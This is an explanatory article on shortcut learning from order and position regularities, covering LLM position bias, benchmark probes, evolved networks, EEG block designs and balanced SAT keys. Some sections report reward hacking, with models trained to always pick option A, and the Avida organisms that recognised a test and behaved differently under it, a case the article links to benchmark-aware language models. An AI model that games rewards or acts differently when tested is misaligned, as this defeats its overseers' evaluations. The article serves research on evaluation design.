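# How AI models exploit regularities in the order and structure of training and tests

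## What counts as a regularity, and how a model can come to use it

Someone has to decide the order and arrangement of the material in an AI model's training and tests. Sometimes that arrangement predicts the right answer, and a model can then score well without doing the task. For example, if a quiz has twenty questions with four options each, A to D, and the correct option is always C, a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) of always answering C scores 100%. If the quiz's author keeps the same questions and options but puts each correct option in a random position, the same policy scores 25% on average, no better than guessing.

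The run of Cs is a *structural regularity*, a pattern in the order, position, length or setup of training or test items that lets a model predict reward or the right answer without solving the task. A *shortcut* is a policy that earns reward by using such a pattern instead of doing the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. This includes cues inside the content of a question, such as a telltale phrase. Structural regularities lie outside the content, so a designer can change them without rewriting any questions.

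An *item* is one question or trial in a test or a training set. The *answer key* lists the positions of the correct options, so the quiz has the key C, C, C and so on to the end. *Chance level* is the score of a guesser who uses no information, which is 1/k for k options. The *harness* is the software that sets up a test, runs the model and scores the result. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means, since it ties together the data, prompts, tools and scorer. The harness often also fixes the order of the options. The *curriculum* is the schedule that decides when each example or task appears in training.

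### Training, context and agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each possible next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a reward, and an algorithm changes the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) contrasts scorers that draw on human preferences with programs that check the answer. A checking program typically gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls this the standard approach to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

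Each attempt is an *episode*, one run from start to termination, and the number of steps it lasts is its *horizon*. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) describes language models in these terms, with the prompt as the starting state, every token as an action, and the reward coming at the end. This kind of reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If C is correct, choosing it earns 1 whether the model did careful algebra or picked C out of habit.

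In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from the text it is currently given. Its weights don't change, so it loses the pattern when that text is removed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, using the same facts for both. One dataset described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, and the test asked for the name given the description. Fine-tuned models scored near zero, while models with the whole dataset in the prompt scored close to perfect. A model may therefore infer something from a prompt that it would not have learned by training on the same material.

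An AI agent is a model that repeatedly runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next step until the episode ends. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes agent evaluations as covering tool use and long tasks. It lists scaffolding (the software around the model) and how the sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works in) is configured among the extra things evaluators have to consider. Both can contain regularities that a paper quiz would not have, such as a file that is in the same folder in every task.

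### Regularity, bias and exploitation

A regularity is a property of the data. *Position bias* is a model's tendency to choose an option because of its position, whether or not the answer key rewards that. A model exploits a regularity only if its behaviour tracks it, so that when the designer moves the correct answers from C to B in the training data or in the worked examples, the model's answers move to B as well.

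A single score can hide the difference. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on 11,990 four-option items published by Ukraine's judicial qualification commission for its exam for judges. The answer key is slightly uneven: A is correct in 28.9% of items, B and C in 24.8% each, and D in 21.5%. Ovcharov showed models only the options, without the questions, and measured how often they chose the correct one. On a filtered set of 8,128 items, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 29.2%. This is above chance, but the model answered A on 92% of the items, so the score is weak evidence that it could recognise correct law from the options alone.

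To find out what such a habit is worth, Ovcharov computed the score that a model's letter preferences would earn if it ignored the options entirely:

habit score = q(A)·p(A) + q(B)·p(B) + q(C)·p(C) + q(D)·p(D)

Here q is the share of the model's answers at each letter and p the share of correct options there. For Llama 3.1 8B this comes to 28.7%, which leaves half a percentage point of its score for everything else. Llama's bias happened to match the exam's lean towards A, but the model was almost certainly not exploiting that lean, since other models had quite different biases on the same items. Ministral 8B picked A 2% of the time, and its letter preferences alone would score 23.8%, slightly less than guessing. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for correcting such scores, uses the term "lucky rate" for what a model gains this way.

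Ok, Park and Lee (2026) note in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that counting letters can also make an unbiased model look biased, because an uneven answer key tilts the counts. Somebody who knew all of Ukrainian law would answer A on 28.9% of the judges' items. Rearranging the options separates a biased model from one that is following an uneven key. Ok and colleagues measure the *flip rate*, the share of items on which a model chooses different content when only the order of the options changes. A model that answers A to everything flips on every item, because A holds a different text each time. A model that has settled firmly on one wrong answer never flips, so a low flip rate doesn't prove competence.

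### Measuring the gain from structure

The *gain from structure* is the best score obtainable from order, position and setup alone, minus the chance level. It measures how much a regularity could be worth, not whether any model uses it. For the all-C quiz, the gain is 100 − 25 = 75 percentage points. For the judges' exam, always answering A gains 3.9 points. That is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically move the figure by about 0.4 points with nearly 12,000 items.

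The word "best" matters in this definition because trying a few simple rules gives only a lower bound on the gain. Suppose the quiz's key repeated A, B, C, D. Each letter would be correct five times, so giving the same letter every time would gain nothing, but a policy that chooses the letter by question number would gain the full 75 points.

A more thorough way to search for a rule is to train a model to find it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this for benchmarks that are supposed to require looking at images or video. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing once. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, training raised the model's score from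 24.7 to 42.7, although it was given no video. One reason is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Their model uses the wording of the questions, so it can pick up regularities beyond order and position, but the procedure works equally well with a model given only each item's position and setup.

Training a text-only probe can reveal differences between benchmarks that its untrained scores miss. Before training, the text-only model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions selected because they need the image. Those scores suggest that the two benchmarks are about equally resistant to text-only shortcuts, but training raised the first score by 13.6 points and the second by 5.4. Brown and colleagues still treat such results as lower bounds, since a stronger probe might find more shortcuts.

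Scoring the probe on questions it did not train on guards against a false alarm. Even if the author of a twenty-question quiz positions every correct answer at random, the most common letter in the key will usually appear seven times or more. Someone who picks that letter after looking at the key seems to gain ten percentage points over chance, but the gain disappears with the next random key. If the author keeps reusing the same key, though, any learner that sees it often enough can gain those ten points.

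### Two routes to a shortcut

Training can build a shortcut into a model's weights over many episodes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions, always put the correct option at A, and rewarded models for choosing it and for using the right answer format. The models first answered with only a letter, and later stages of training added written reasoning. Although every label was correct and no wrong answer was rewarded, solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. When the researchers randomized the positions, they found that several of the models had learned to choose A.

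*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework to get the right answers. It counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. On that view, a task with a correct reward but a lopsided set of questions is badly specified, which is a reason to place the fault in the task rather than in how the model learned it.

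A model can also infer the shortcut from its context alone, without training on the test. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 questions out of random words, gave each four random options, and marked one at random as correct. Understanding language can't improve on the 25% expected from guessing on such a test. The models received a *few-shot prompt*, which shows solved examples (here five) before the question. Some models scored above 95% when the correct option was in the same position in all the examples and in the question, but all thirteen scored about 25% when the options were in their original random order.

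*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), which compares what models gain from context and from weights, distinguishes two ways a context can help. It can provide information about the question at hand. It can also correct the model's expectations about which outputs are likely, which the paper calls "prior repair", and even an unrelated context can do this. For example, five solved examples that all have the answer C are good evidence that the sixth answer is also C, even if they contain no information about the sixth question.

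Designers have two places to check for regularities: the training data and the answers visible in context. A model learns a shortcut in its weights only if the regularity lasts through much of training, and it then applies the shortcut even in tests where the regularity is absent. A model can pick up a regularity in context from only a handful of visible answers, which shuffling the training data does not remove.

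### Four remedies

*Independent randomization* means drawing each order or position by chance, without regard to the others. In the twenty-question quiz, every correct option has a one-in-four chance of landing on each letter, whatever came before. Streaks such as C, C, C can occur, and the totals for each letter will usually be uneven.

*Balancing* means arranging the answer options so that the correct one falls in each position about equally often, say five times per letter. The positions then depend on one another, so a test taker who knows the earlier answers can narrow down the later ones.

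Under *one fixed shuffle*, the designer randomizes once and reuses the result for every model that takes the test or for every pass through the training data. The same choices exist outside multiple-choice tests. For example, an environment can draw a new random starting position for each episode, or draw one at the start and use it in every episode.

*Scoring under every order* means giving the model each item several times with the options rearranged and averaging the results. Four options have 24 orders, but a version that takes less compute uses only the four rotations (A B C D, D A B C, and so on). Ok and colleagues call these rotations a balanced set of orderings, which differs from a balanced answer key, because each option appears in each position once.

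If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct option is at a given letter equals the rate at which it picks that letter. Those rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy over the four placements is exactly 25%, whichever letters it prefers. Ovcharov applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that strongly favors the last option, again with the questions hidden. The model picked the correct option 12% of the time when that option was at A and 65% of the time when it was at D. Its average over the four placements was about 36%. Position cannot account for the 11 points above chance, so the model must have got them from the wording of the options.

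## Evolved networks and organisms that learned the order of the test

Shortcuts based on order are older than language models, and some early cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms create a population of random candidates, score each one with a *fitness function*, and fill the next generation with mutated copies of the high scorers. If a regularity lasts for many generations, selection can build a shortcut into the genome (the string of symbols that specifies a candidate), much as reinforcement learning builds one into a model's weights.

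### Baxter's networks

*The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025; first appeared in 1992) describes an attempt to evolve small neural networks that could learn. Every node's activation and every connection's strength was either +1 or −1. The genome specified which nodes were connected, which connections could change, and one rule for changing them. The rule could use only the activations of the nodes at either end of a connection.

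The networks had to learn the four Boolean functions of one variable. Each function takes an input of +1 or −1. One always returns −1, one always returns +1, one copies the input, and one reverses it. To teach a function, the program held the input and output nodes at a correct pair of values while the network updated itself four times, then did the same with the other pair. To test the network, it held only the input node, waited four updates, and checked the output after each of the next four. With four checks for each of the two inputs to each function, a network could make up to 32 errors. Its fitness was 1/(1 + errors), so a perfect network scored 1.

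At first, Baxter kept the functions and training pairs in the same order throughout the evolutionary run and always used the same number of updates. The resulting networks learned correctly only under those conditions and failed after even slight changes. Baxter gives no error counts for them and doesn't identify their shortcuts. The fixed number of updates could have mattered because a network that cycles through several states while learning might be in the right state after four updates and a wrong one after five. The networks' sensitivity to the order of the functions is harder to explain, since Baxter reports that the program reset the changeable connections and the hidden nodes (those between input and output) to random values before each function.

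In later experiments, Baxter randomized the order of the functions, the order of the pairs, and the number of updates, which varied from four to eight. Baxter also tested each network several times per generation, with new random conditions for each test. After trying two to six tests per generation, Baxter found that five was the smallest number that consistently produced general learners.

To check for general learning, Baxter retested the best network of each generation under all 480 possible combinations of conditions: 24 orders of the functions, two orders of the pairs in training, two in testing, and five possible numbers of updates. With 16 random starting states for each combination, the check covered 7,680 environments. Four of five evolutionary runs produced a network that made no errors in any environment, the fastest within 35 generations. Baxter gave up on the fifth run after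 200 generations.

Baxter gives two reasons why the networks didn't adapt to five sets of conditions instead of one. The next generation faced five new sets, so a parent's adaptations to its own five were of little use to its offspring. Also, learning under five sets seemed to be about as hard for these networks as learning under all of them, so a network that could do the first could probably do the second.

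Changing the conditions every generation can't be sufficient, because Baxter also did this with only two tests, and two tests did not work reliably. One advantage of using more tests is that networks are less likely to pass by luck. A network that learns correctly under half of all conditions has a 1 in 4 chance of passing two random tests, but only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. In a population of 8,192, some such networks will still pass all five. Consistent with this, Baxter's plot of a typical run shows that the best network's score on the full check stayed low for several generations after its score on the five tests became perfect.

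The second reason depends on the task. Baxter found that one successful network had four resting states for each input and no cycles of two or more states. Each function corresponded to one resting state per input, and the training pairs moved the network into the right ones. Once the network had settled, extra updates changed nothing. A network this small may have had no simpler way to pass five varied tests, but a larger one would have more room for special cases, so five tests might not be enough for it.

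### Alternating food and poison

The next two cases come mainly from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes. The organizers asked researchers on mailing lists for stories of surprising results, chose the best from 90 submissions, and made the contributors co-authors. The stories are therefore first-hand, but the researchers told them afterward and mostly without measurements. A collection of surprises also can't show how common such failures are.

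The research behind *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) examined how networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. A simulated animal, controlled by an evolved network, met a series of objects and could eat or ignore each one. Eating food produced a reward signal, and eating poison produced a punishment signal. The researchers randomized which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not build a fact such as "apples are food" into the genome, and each network had to learn during its own lifetime which objects were safe to eat.

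This removed one regularity but left another, because food and poison always came in alternation. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They had learned to reverse their most recent reward, which let them alternate between eating and ignoring. In its simplest form, the rule is to do the opposite of last time, starting with eating:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
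|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response | eat | ignore | eat | ignore |
| Alternating order | food (right) | poison (right) | food (right) | poison (right) |
| One random order | food (right) | poison (right) | poison (wrong) | food (wrong) |

When food and poison alternate, the rule is always right, whichever objects are edible. If each position is equally likely to hold food or poison, the rule is right half the time on average, no better than eating everything. Lehman and colleagues report that randomizing the order easily solved the problem.

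The 2015 paper confirms the fix but doesn't mention the failure. In the published design, each simulated lifetime had six seasons of five days, alternating between summer and winter. Each season had four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animal met all four every day in a random order. During evolution, each network lived through four lifetimes per generation, with new orders and new poisons.

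These orders are random, but every day contains exactly two foods and two poisons. Once one food has appeared, two of the three remaining items are poison. The next item on the same day is therefore of the opposite kind two times out of three, which is a weaker form of the original alternation.

Without looking at the items, a network could use this structure to gain at most 17 percentage points over the 50% expected from guessing. The animal learns whether an item was food only by eating it, so the best policy is to keep eating until it has found two foods and then ignore the rest of the day's items. There are six possible orders of two foods (F) and two poisons (P). The policy makes four correct decisions in FFPP, three each in FPFP and PFFP, and two each in the other three, for a total of 16 out of 24, or 67%.

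The published scores are too high for this policy to produce. On a scale where eating everything scores 0.5 and perfect choices score 1, networks that evolution selected for performance alone had a median of 0.78 in new lifetimes. Networks that it also selected for having few connections reached 0.94. Both groups must have used information about the items, although some networks may also have gained a little from the balanced order.

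Ellefsen and colleagues put the number of possible environments at 25,920, but this seems to be a mistake, because they multiplied the 24 possible orders for each day by the 30 days in a lifetime. With a separate shuffle every day, the number of sequences is 24 to the power of 30, or more than 10^41, even before the choice of which items are poisonous. Evolution could have sampled only a tiny fraction of these. Memorization would be a concern if there were only 25,920 environments, because 20,000 generations with four lifetimes each would have covered most of them.

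### Ofria's organisms

In the third case the learners were computer programs that copy themselves. *Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes the software that runs these programs. Each program, or organism, runs on a simulated processor and occasionally makes errors when copying itself, which act as mutations. It can read numbers from its environment, compute with them and output the results. When it performs computations that the experimenter has chosen, its processor runs faster and it can produce more offspring.

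Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. He tried to prevent them from evolving faster replication, which would have obscured the effect. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as intended, but later started to rise.

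The test environment gave the organisms the same input numbers every time. Some organisms evolved to recognize these numbers and stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore detected no improvement, so they passed, and in the normal environment they replicated faster than their ancestors.

In an earlier account in Discover (2005), based on an interview with Ofria, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognized the test. The article doesn't say that they stopped replicating. Either response would let an organism pass, because one that skips the rewarded computations loses the extra speed they bring. In both accounts, the organisms recognized the test by its input numbers.

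Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now used randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. For example, a program could perform a task only when its first input is odd.

Suppose that 100 new mutants each have a 50% chance of performing a task in any given run, and that the task makes them replicate faster. In the test, about 50 perform it and are eliminated, while the other 50 look no faster than their parents and survive. Back in the normal environment, about 25 of the survivors perform the task and replicate faster. If *p* is the chance of performing the task, the share that both passes the test and then benefits is

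(1 − *p*) × *p*

This is zero for organisms that always perform the task, since the test eliminates them all, and for those that never perform it. It is highest, at 25%, when *p* is one half.

The losses also occurred only once per mutation, because the system tested only mutants. Exact copies of a survivor could multiply without another test. If the task doubles the replication rate, a lineage that performs it half the time grows on average about 1.5 times as fast as its parents' lineage. After two generations it has made up for the half the test removed, since 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 1.13.

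Repeating the test worked for Baxter but would have helped less here. Baxter's networks had to succeed in every test, so each additional test made a narrow shortcut less useful. Ofria's organisms only had to avoid looking fast. Ten tests would let through 1 in 1,024 of the organisms that performed the task half of the time and 35% of those that performed it a tenth of the time, so improvement would slow but not stop.

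In the first two experiments, the networks scored well because the fixed presentation helped them produce correct answers, and randomizing it removed that help. Ofria's organisms gained by behaving differently in the test than outside it, and language models that recognize a benchmark could also behave differently. Once the inputs matched, an organism could no longer tell the test from the outside environment. But being slow in the test and fast afterwards was still an advantage, and organisms whose behaviour varied could get it by chance.

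Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each organism's line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism that replicated slowly on one occasion could still be eliminated for replicating quickly on another.

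## Brain-signal classifiers and stimuli shown in blocks

The simulated animals that alternated between eating and ignoring food could follow its order because they remembered their last reward. A classifier that receives one recording at a time can't remember earlier ones, but it can still exploit the order of an experiment if something in each recording reveals when it was made. Two research groups have argued since 2018 about whether this happened in a well-known study of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

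### The experiment and the suspected shortcut

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues tried to identify from EEG what kind of object a person was looking at. Six people viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as dogs, pianos and pizzas. Each photograph stayed on the screen for half a second. All 50 photographs of a class appeared consecutively in one 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of black screen before the next class.

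The researchers cut the EEG into trials, one for each photograph and person, and trained a neural network to predict the photograph's class. They used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the network and 10% for the final test. They kept all six people's responses to a photograph in the same part of the split, so the test contained no photograph from the training set. The best version classified 82.9% of test trials correctly. Chance was 2.5%, and the best earlier result that Spampinato and colleagues cited was 29% with only 12 classes.

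This precaution still left trials from the same block in both the training and test sets. On average, 40 of the 50 trials in each block went into the training set and five into the test set, so each test trial came from the same 25-second block as about 40 training trials of its own class.

That matters because EEG also contains slow changes unrelated to the pictures, for example from the skin under the electrodes. Suppose the voltage at one electrode drifts up from around 10 units during the dog block to around 12 during the cat block. The network is then trained on 40 dog trials near 10 and 40 cat trials near 12. When a test trial has a voltage of 10.1, the network can correctly answer "dog" even if the trial contains no trace of the brain's response to a dog. A single electrode might return to 10 during some later block, but 128 electrodes drifting in different ways could give almost every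 block a distinct combination of voltages.

The regularity is the order of the classes, and the drift lets a classifier infer where each trial falls in that order. Someone who knew only the time of each trial could name every trial's class correctly, so this structure raised the achievable accuracy by 97.5 percentage points.

### Mixing the classes

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, first looked for the shortcut in the original data. They cut each trial to a single random millisecond from the time the photograph was on the screen. The original type of network still scored 92.9%. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to recognize an object, so the network was probably using something that stayed constant throughout the trial.

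They then made new recordings with the same photographs. One recording kept the original blocks, and another kept the timing but mixed the classes at random. The table gives the accuracy of five kinds of classifier for the first person they recorded:

| Classifier | Classes in blocks | Classes mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training trials) | 100.0% | 1.4% |
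| Support vector machine (draws boundaries between classes) | 100.0% | 2.7% |
| 1D CNN (slides small filters along the signal) | 85.9% | 2.1% |
| LSTM (reads the signal step by step, as in the original study) | 63.1% | 0.7% |
| Simple two-layer network | 21.9% | 1.5% |

The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020), found the same broad pattern in six people.

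Mixing the classes removes the time cue, but it might also weaken the brain's response to each picture, and either could explain the fall to chance. Li and colleagues therefore gave each block of 50 photographs in the mixed recordings an arbitrary label and trained the classifiers to predict it. Accuracy was nearly perfect, although the photographs in a block had no class in common, so the time cue was enough in these recordings to produce scores like those of the original study.

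The 2017 paper, which reported 83% accuracy, described a filter that would have removed slow drift, but its researchers later told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. When Li's group ran the original code on the original data and removed all frequencies below 5 Hz, accuracy fell from about 93% to 29.7%. Most of the original performance therefore depended on very slow changes in the signal. The remaining accuracy is still far above chance, and the two groups disagree about its source.

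### Recording a second session

One possible fix is to train the classifier on one session and test it on another. Li and colleagues tried this with a person who did the block experiment three times, twice in the same order and once with both the classes and the photographs in a different order.

When the two sessions showed the blocks in the same order, accuracy on unfiltered data was much lower than within a single session, but still above chance. When the orders differed, accuracy fell to chance. The drift seems to depend partly on the time since the session started, so the tenth block of one session resembles the tenth block of another.

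The comparison of orders is weaker than it looks because it involves one person and the paper describes it inconsistently. The overview describes the data behind the different-order result as unfiltered, but the detailed account describes them as filtered. Filtering alone had reduced the same-order result to chance, so only a comparison on unfiltered data can isolate the effect of order.

### The original group's reply

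In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues agreed that drift had inflated the 83%, but argued that drift made little difference once they filtered the data properly. With only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8% on the original recordings, and the 2017 network scored 21.8%.

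Palazzo and colleagues checked for a remaining time cue using the ten-second black screens between blocks. A classifier that relies on drift should assign a blank trial to the class shown just before or just after it. They counted either answer as correct, which makes chance level 5%, and their classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. This is good evidence against a cue that continues smoothly through the pauses, but the test would miss a cue that is present only while someone is watching pictures, such as how tense their face was during a particular block.

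They also repeated the test with mixed classes and arbitrary block labels. Their classifiers scored between 5.1% and 11.4%, compared with 53% for the 1D CNN on Li's recordings. The time cue was clearly weaker in their data, but the test was also harder because each label covered only about 25 trials per person, half as many as each class had in the original experiment. The top score, 11.4% on data restricted to 55–95 Hz, is still more than four times chance. Filtering out slow frequencies evidently doesn't remove the whole cue, possibly because the strength of fast activity can itself change slowly.

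Palazzo and colleagues blamed the strong cue in Li's data on how Li's group ran its sessions. The original study had four sessions, each with about four minutes of pictures, and rests between them. Li's sessions lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, which could make people inattentive and leave drift as the main signal. Palazzo's group supported this by showing that the 1D CNN gained 4 percentage points from time alone in four-minute sessions, 17 in an 11-minute session and 50 in a 23-minute session. These figures fit the explanation, but the first comes from blank screens and the last from another laboratory, so the sessions differed in more than duration.

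Palazzo and colleagues' other main criticism was that Li's group trained a separate classifier for each person, while the original study pooled data from all six. Drift differs between people, so they expected a pooled classifier to rely more on what people's responses to a class have in common. Their results don't support this for their best network, EEG-ChannelNet. Pooling raised its accuracy on the block recordings from 22.0% to 40.5%, but also raised its accuracy on arbitrary block labels from 8.9% to 15.8%. When they added a strong time cue to the block data, pooling raised EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy from 80.3% to 91.6%, although it sharply lowered the 1D CNN's.

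This is less surprising because a pooled test set still contains trials from the same people and blocks as the training set. The reply cites research that identified individuals from their EEG with 95 to 100% accuracy. A large enough network could recognize the person and then use that person's drift to identify the block.

When Palazzo and colleagues trained on the true classes of their own mixed recordings, every classifier scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, so both groups found that classifiers performed at chance with mixed classes. In their reply, Palazzo and colleagues explain that the brain's responses overlap when pictures are shown for half a second each without gaps, and that people think more about the category when they see 50 dogs in a row. They may be right, in which case a block recording could contain real information about the class. But the same 25 seconds would also contain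 the time cue, and there is no way to tell from the original data how much each contributes.

### What remained with randomized trials

In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) used much more data to look for a weaker signal. The paper comes from the same laboratory as Li's. One man viewed 40,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions with breaks. Each photograph was shown for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank. The researchers checked in every run that his brain was responding to the pictures appearing. These changes address several of the reply's objections, though each run still lasted 20 minutes.

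Three of the eight classifiers scored above chance (2.5%) on all 40 classes: EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG (7.0%), the 1D CNN (5.1%) and the support vector machine (5.0%). A fourth, SyncNet, beat chance only on smaller sets of classes. The LSTM from the original study scored 2.2%, and EEG-ChannelNet, which had reached 48.8% on block recordings, scored 2.5%. More data would probably not have helped much, since EEGNet had already reached 7.4% with half of the dataset.

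Drift is unlikely to explain even these small gains. Each run of 400 photographs contained exactly ten of every class, in random order. For each trial, only nine of the other 399 share its class, so copying the label of another trial from the same run would be right 2.3% of the time, slightly less than chance. This could help explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier, which scored 100% on Li's unfiltered blocks, scored only 2.1% here.

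Ahmed and colleagues conclude that identifying one of 40 objects from a single EEG trial is infeasible with current methods. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one person's data, and the results don't prove that the filtered block recordings contain no information about objects. But accuracy was never close to 50% in these experiments once class and time were independent, so the 48.8% accuracy is weak evidence that a network can recognize objects from EEG.

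### Why a new split cannot repair the data

The original study scored its classifier on photographs that it had not trained on, which is the standard protection against memorization. It offers no protection against a regularity that runs through the training and test data alike. Someone who suspects this can split the existing recordings differently, but none of the available splits solves the problem:

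- Splitting by photograph leaves training and test trials in the same block.
- Holding out a whole block removes that person's only examples of the class from training.
- Holding out a whole person does separate the blocks. Li and colleagues tried this on the original data, and all their classifiers fell to about chance.

The last result is hard to interpret because brain signals differ so much between people that even a real response may not transfer. Ahmed and colleagues found that, with mixed classes and similar amounts of data, the 1D CNN scored 5.3% within one person and 3.6% when generalizing to a new person.

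Researchers therefore have to break the link between class and time before they record. They can mix the classes at random, or they can show each class in several blocks, vary the order between sessions, and assign each block entirely to either training or testing. Li and colleagues treat a block experiment as contaminated if training and test trials of a class come from the same block or were recorded close together in time, or if the training and test sessions show the classes in the same order.

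Spampinato and colleagues also trained a network to convert photographs into the features that their EEG classifier had learned, and used these features to recognize objects in new photographs. The method worked even without any information from a brain, so its success did not reveal the problem with the recordings. When Li and colleagues replaced the EEG features with random numbers that were similar within each class, the method recognized 95.9% of the objects in a set of 30 new classes, compared with 94.9% for an ordinary image network without the extra step. By 2021, Ahmed and colleagues had listed 21 later works that used the original recordings and therefore had the same problem with the order in which six people had viewed the photographs.

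## The SAT's balanced answer keys and how to beat them

Makers of standardized tests long preferred to balance their answer keys rather than randomize each position independently. Balancing gives anyone who knows some of the answers information about the rest, even though it looks safer. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) estimated what this information was worth on the SAT, an American college admission test.

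### Why test makers balanced their keys

People who write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel found that writers of single questions preferred middle positions to end positions by up to three or four to one. At three to one, B and C would each be correct in 37.5% of four-option items, and someone who always answered B would score 12.5 percentage points above chance. People who guess also prefer the middle, so many of them would benefit from a key that hasn't been balanced.

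Language models that write questions also place the correct answers unevenly, though they don't always favor the middle positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models favored A in most settings, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B. Nearly all the models used D too rarely.

The usual remedy for human-written tests was to balance the key by hand. Bar-Hillel and Attali cite a survey of 46 textbooks and other sources, of which 38 discussed balancing and all but one of those recommended it. They learned how it worked in practice at Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, which produces an entrance exam for the country's universities and where Attali worked at the time. For a section of 25 four-option questions, the institute had three main rules:

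- Each position is correct at least four times and at most nine times.
- The correct answer is never in the same position more than three times in a row.
- Every position appears at least once in any stretch of about a dozen questions.

The institute also wanted a few short runs, so the key would look random. When Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 100,000 random keys, only about 17% met all these requirements, so someone who knew the policy could rule out more than four fifths of the possible keys before reading the questions. The institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this research.

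### Traces in ten published SATs

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, did not publish its policy on answer keys. But a 1997 book contained ten real SATs and their answers, with a total of 1,280 multiple-choice questions, most with five options. Bar-Hillel and Attali compared these answer keys with randomly generated ones.

The correct answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row, although random keys would have produced about seven runs of four or more. It was in the same position as the previous answer 16% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In nine of the ten tests, the correct answers were also spread more evenly across the positions than in a typical random key.

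Each test had three short sections, with 10, 13 and 15 questions, and all 30 of these sections used every position at least once. A random ten-question key has a 48% chance of missing at least one position. Bar-Hillel and Attali give 54%, but 0.54 is the average number of missing positions. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, since random keys would use every position in all 30 sections only about once in 24,000 tries.

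The fuller 2001 manuscript of the paper offers more direct evidence. It reports that Linda Cook of ETS acknowledged in April 2000 that the company practiced "the delicate art of key balancing". All of this evidence concerns tests from the 1990s, not the keys of today's SAT.

### The underdog strategy

Bar-Hillel and Attali proposed a strategy for exploiting a balanced key, which they called the underdog strategy. The test taker answers every question they can, counts how often each position appears among those answers, and chooses the least common position for all the remaining questions.

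Suppose a section has twelve questions with four options, and each letter is correct exactly three times. A student knows nine of the answers:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | B | A | D | C |
| Student knows | B | ? | A | C | A | B | ? | ? | B | A | D | C |

The known answers contain three As, three Bs, two Cs and one D. D is the rarest, so the student answers D to questions 2, 7 and 8 and gets two right. Random guessing would get 0.75 right on average. The example is a little lucky, but if the three unknown questions were picked at random from the twelve, the strategy would still average 1.53 right answers, about twice as many as random guessing.

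The student knows that the missing letters are C, D and D, but not which question has which letter. Answering D to all three gives the highest expected score because D is the most likely answer to each question. Mixing in a C would lower it.

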